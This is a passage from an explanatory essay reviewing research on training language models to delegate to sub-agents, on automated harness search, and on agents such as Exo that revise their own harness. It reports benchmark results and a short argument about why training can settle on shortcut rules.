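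Developers can reward orchestration more directly. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* describes Recursive Agent Optimization, a method that gives partial rewards for sub-agents' work as well as for the main agent's result. O'Connor also points to Conductor, a model trained to direct other models, and to Kimi K2.6, whose developer built a system for running swarms of agents. O'Connor takes the reported gains from both as a sign that training for SPELL might work. These gains are evidence that training can improve delegation within a given system, but in SPELL a model would also have to manage its own turns and context.

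### Teaching a strategy by example

Another way to train a model is to have it imitate successful runs, as *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* did with artificial tasks. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 records of earlier RLM runs and some material from each benchmark that they had kept separate from the test questions. Opus 5.5 proposed a program for solving that kind of task, then built artificial tasks that the program could solve. An RLM attempted these tasks with the program as a hint. The researchers kept 8,015 good runs by the main model and 1,465 by sub-agents, and trained Qwen3.8-27B to reproduce them.

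The resulting model, RLM-27B, delegated in 97.4% of its test runs, compared with 43.2% before training. Its average score rose from 46.1 to 58.5, and it took 6.5 turns per run instead of 18.4. Reinforcement learning on the same artificial tasks, without the hints, had raised the share of runs with delegation only to 45.2%, so the tasks alone were not enough to make the model delegate consistently.

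RLM-27B writes its own programs, but it learned the strategies behind them from examples that Opus 5.5 helped design. Opus 5.5 also had information about which kinds of benchmark RLM-27B would be tested on. The result is good evidence that training can produce a chosen style of orchestration, but much weaker evidence that a model will find a good style by itself.

Imitation can also pass on mistakes. Zhang and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B on 1,000 examples from runs by Qwen3-Coder. The larger model misused the marker for a written answer in 16% of turns and the marker for an answer stored in a variable in 13%. The researchers corrected these errors with a program before training, which made the small model much better. The trained model outperformed the original Qwen3-8B by a median of 28% across four benchmarks and worked more than three times as fast, although the examples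 came from unrelated tasks.

### When a good strategy makes results worse

A model may do worse when it adopts a strategy it has not practiced. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* tested this by joining tasks into chains of four. The model had at most two attempts at each task and had to solve it to unlock the next. By default, both Qwen3.8-27B and RLM-27B worked through the whole chain in a single history, which grew longer with each task. A better plan might be to solve one task and start a fresh copy of the RLM to handle the rest. The researchers suggested this plan in a hint, and separately trained both models on examples of it.

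| Model | Chains solved by default | With the hint | After training on examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.3% | 12.4% | 9.9% |
| RLM-27B | 55.2% | 47.2% | 77.5% |

The hint made both models worse. The plan itself suited RLM-27B, which did far better after training on examples, but the same examples made Qwen3.8-27B worse still. Qwen3.8-27B solved individual tasks only 57.7% of the time, compared with 97.5% for RLM-27B, so when it handed the remaining tasks to a fresh copy, the copy often failed.

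Even RLM-27B, which had the best result, was less reliable within a chain than on separate tasks. If it had been equally reliable on both, it would have solved at least 0.975^4, or about 90%, of the chains.

### When training finds a shortcut

Training can also select a bad rule when the model can express a better one. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this with small transformers and nested arithmetic expressions, such as add(square(3), 1), with every result taken modulo 10. Three of the researchers had earlier proved the theorem about how much text a recursive model must read at once.

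Two kinds of model were trained on the same worked solutions. One read the full record of each calculation, while the other, a recursive model, read only the text of the sub-question it was working on. The table shows how often each gave the correct final answer, by the calculation's length relative to the longest in training.

| Length relative to the training limit | Recursive model | Model that read the full record |
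|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| More than 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

On the longest calculations, the model with the full record did no better than guessing a digit at random, which would be right about 10% of the time.

The gap does not come from a lack of expressive power. Yang and colleagues proved that a transformer reading the full record can pick out the current sub-question and apply the same rule as the recursive model, with only a fixed number of extra layers and a constant factor more parameters. But training doesn't necessarily find this rule, because a simpler one may fit the same data.

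For example, suppose a learner has to recognize strings of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, and it trains on every string of up to four characters. Only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that accepts only those two strings fits the training data and may be simpler than a rule that compares the two counts, but it wrongly rejects 000111. Similarly, the full record of a calculation may contain an earlier result that happened to equal the final answer throughout training. A model can learn to copy that result instead of doing the calculation.

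Yang and colleagues made this argument precise. Let x be the full record and Π(x) the part that belongs to the current sub-question. Suppose a learner always chooses the simplest rule that fits its training data, and that it has found a rule f that is simpler than any fitting rule that reads only Π(x). Then for some training record x,

f(Π(x)) ≠ f(x)

so the learner gives the correct answer within the full record but a different one when it sees the same sub-question alone. The proof is short. If f gave the same answer in both cases for every training record, then applying f to Π(x) would also fit the data. That would be a rule that reads only the sub-question and is no more complicated than f, which contradicts the assumption.

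This weakens O'Connor's argument that learned orchestration may overtake human designs, because a human-designed restriction helped the model learn a rule that worked on longer problems. A self-programmed agent could impose the same restriction by giving each self-call only its own sub-question, but it would first have to learn to do so. The experiment doesn't test whether a model would choose this restriction itself, because the training examples already showed where to begin and end each sub-question.

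### Searching for better harnesses

Developers can have a model propose many harnesses and test them, instead of relying on one completion. In Automated Design of Agentic Systems, by Hu, Lu and Clune, a model called the meta-agent writes new agents and adds them to a growing archive of designs. The search results therefore depend on what the meta-agent tends to propose.

If each proposal has an independent probability P of containing a policy, then the chance of seeing it at least once in n proposals is

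1 − (1 − P)^n

For P = 0.5%, this is about 7% after 15 proposals and 99% after 1,000. In a real search the proposals are not independent, because each one can build on earlier test results. This can make a good design much easier to find, but it can also keep the search close to its starting point.

*HarnessX* (2026), by the Darwin Agent Team, reported a search of this kind on five benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 read the records of a harness's runs, planned changes, wrote the code and reviewed it. A fixed set of checks then accepted or rejected each change. Three other models used the harnesses to do the tasks, and the search ran for up to 15 rounds.

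The success rate improved for 14 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, and the average gain across all 15 was 14.5 percentage points. The largest gain was on ALFWorld, a simulated household, where Qwen3.5-9B went from 53% to 97%. The search could change nine aspects of a harness, including memory, safety rules and the choice of model, but it most often changed the tools and the model's input at each step. GPT-5.4 had also used SPELL mostly for these two things.

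These gains probably overstate how well the new harnesses would work elsewhere. The researchers measured success on the same tasks the search had used, and for most benchmarks they reported the best round. On GAIA, a set of multi-step research questions, they put the margin of error for one round at about 8.5 points. The best of 15 such measurements will tend to be too high even if nothing has improved.

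The search could also undo its earlier gains. With GPT-5.4 on GAIA, a single harness peaked at 73.8% in the fourth round, no higher than its starting score, and fell to 49.5% by the end. Each change might help with some questions but slightly hurt others, and the checks didn't detect these small losses as they accumulated. When the system kept several harnesses and sent each task to the one with the best earlier results, it finished at 87.4%.

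Replacing the four-stage search process with a single agent changed this result by only one task in 103, to 86.4%, though the single agent used about 14% more tokens. With a capable meta-agent, being able to keep separate harnesses for different tasks apparently mattered much more than the design of the search.

### Agents that revise their own harness

A search like this needs a set of test tasks and repeats them many times. Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues (2026), in *Exo*, instead let an agent change its harness while it works. The agent can edit the code for its tools, its context, its model calls and even its rules for deciding when to make further changes. A protected layer keeps a permanent history and decides whether to activate each new version. If π is the current harness and π′ is the proposed one, the rule is

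next harness = π′ if the check accepts π′, and π otherwise

By default, the check requires only that the new code builds. The agent can therefore choose from a very wide range of policies, including bad ones, but the permanent history and saved versions make it possible to recover from a mistake.

Krentsel and colleagues gave Exo long tasks in a game based on RuneScape, using the model GPT-6.1 Sol. When the goal was to train a character's combat skills, the agent made 16 changes to its harness. It first wrote a tool that carried out a series of attacks. After several failures, it changed the tool to give up sooner on targets it could not reach. It then wrote a longer routine that chose the weakest skill, trained it for three minutes, collected nearby resources and stopped if the character's health was low. It also shortened its context to include summaries of only four earlier turns.

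These changes replaced many separate model calls with ordinary code. They cost money at first, and after ten minutes Exo had spent $0.31 while the coding agent Codex had spent $0.12. After 86 minutes, Exo had spent less than Codex. Exo finished the task for $3.71 and Codex for $7.26. When both repeated the task with a new character and kept what they had learned, Exo spent $1.92 and Codex spent $6.87.

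Exo and Codex differ in many ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of self-revision. Krentsel and colleagues used a better control on three other benchmarks, a version that started with the same harness but couldn't edit it. Both versions used GPT-5.6 Sol. On AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated apps on which SPELL did badly, each version practiced on 50 tasks with feedback, then attempted 100 new variants.

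| Benchmark | Measure | Fixed harness | Self-revising harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | New tasks passed | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| AppWorld | Cost per new task | $0.359 | $0.141 |
| Faults in computer services | Median time to diagnose | 81 seconds | 53 seconds |
| Faults in computer services | Cost per fault | $0.892 | $0.584 |
| Software repairs | Issues resolved | 100% | 100% |
| Software repairs | Cost per issue | $0.507 | $0.436 |

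Letting the agent revise the harness made it cheaper and faster but did not help it solve more tasks. Success rates on AppWorld and the software repairs were already almost as high as they could be. Even including the cost of learning, the total cost on AppWorld fell from $57.36 to $32.70.

The agent's designs varied across three AppWorld runs, even though each run began with the same harness and used the same tasks in the same order. In two runs, the agent wrote a few general tools, such as one that fetched the documentation for several apps at once. In the third, it wrote many tools for particular situations and spent more while learning. All three harnesses reduced the cost of new tasks, but a single run would have given a misleading picture of what this model tends to write.

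The benefit depended on the work and the model. Quests in the game have largely different steps, so a tool written for one is rarely useful for another. Exo spent $0.28 per quest point on them, compared with $0.24 for Codex and $0.21 for Pi, a simpler coding agent. When Krentsel and colleagues used the weaker model GPT-5-mini on AppWorld, it made few changes and never reused its new tools on the test tasks. Its success rate was 59% with self-revision and 55% without, at nearly the same cost.

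In Claude Code's dynamic workflows, Claude writes a script to coordinate many agents, which gives it similar freedom for a single job. *HarnessX* points out that the feature works within one session and does not itself improve its scripts between sessions. To reuse a good workflow, a user has to save it or ask for it again, while Exo carries its revised harness into later tasks.

### How far the gains carry

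Some of the gains from training extend well beyond the original tasks. In one experiment in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, an RLM was trained on texts of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens and tested on texts of two to four million. Its results improved on both the short and long texts. But the main model's programs for long texts closely resembled successful ones from training. The model had learned a program that works at many lengths and reused it. This is useful, but it is little evidence about whether the model would write a different program for a task that needed one.

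Training can make a model's programs less varied. For a given prompt, the probabilities of all completions add up to 1, so making one kind of program more likely must make others less likely. RLM-27B delegated in 97.4% of its test runs. Delegating this often helped on average, but not on every benchmark. The version of Qwen3.8-27B trained by reinforcement learning on the artificial tasks delegated in fewer than half its runs, yet it scored higher than RLM-27B on four of the eight benchmarks. On OOLONG-Real, it scored 49.5 to RLM-27B's 43.2.
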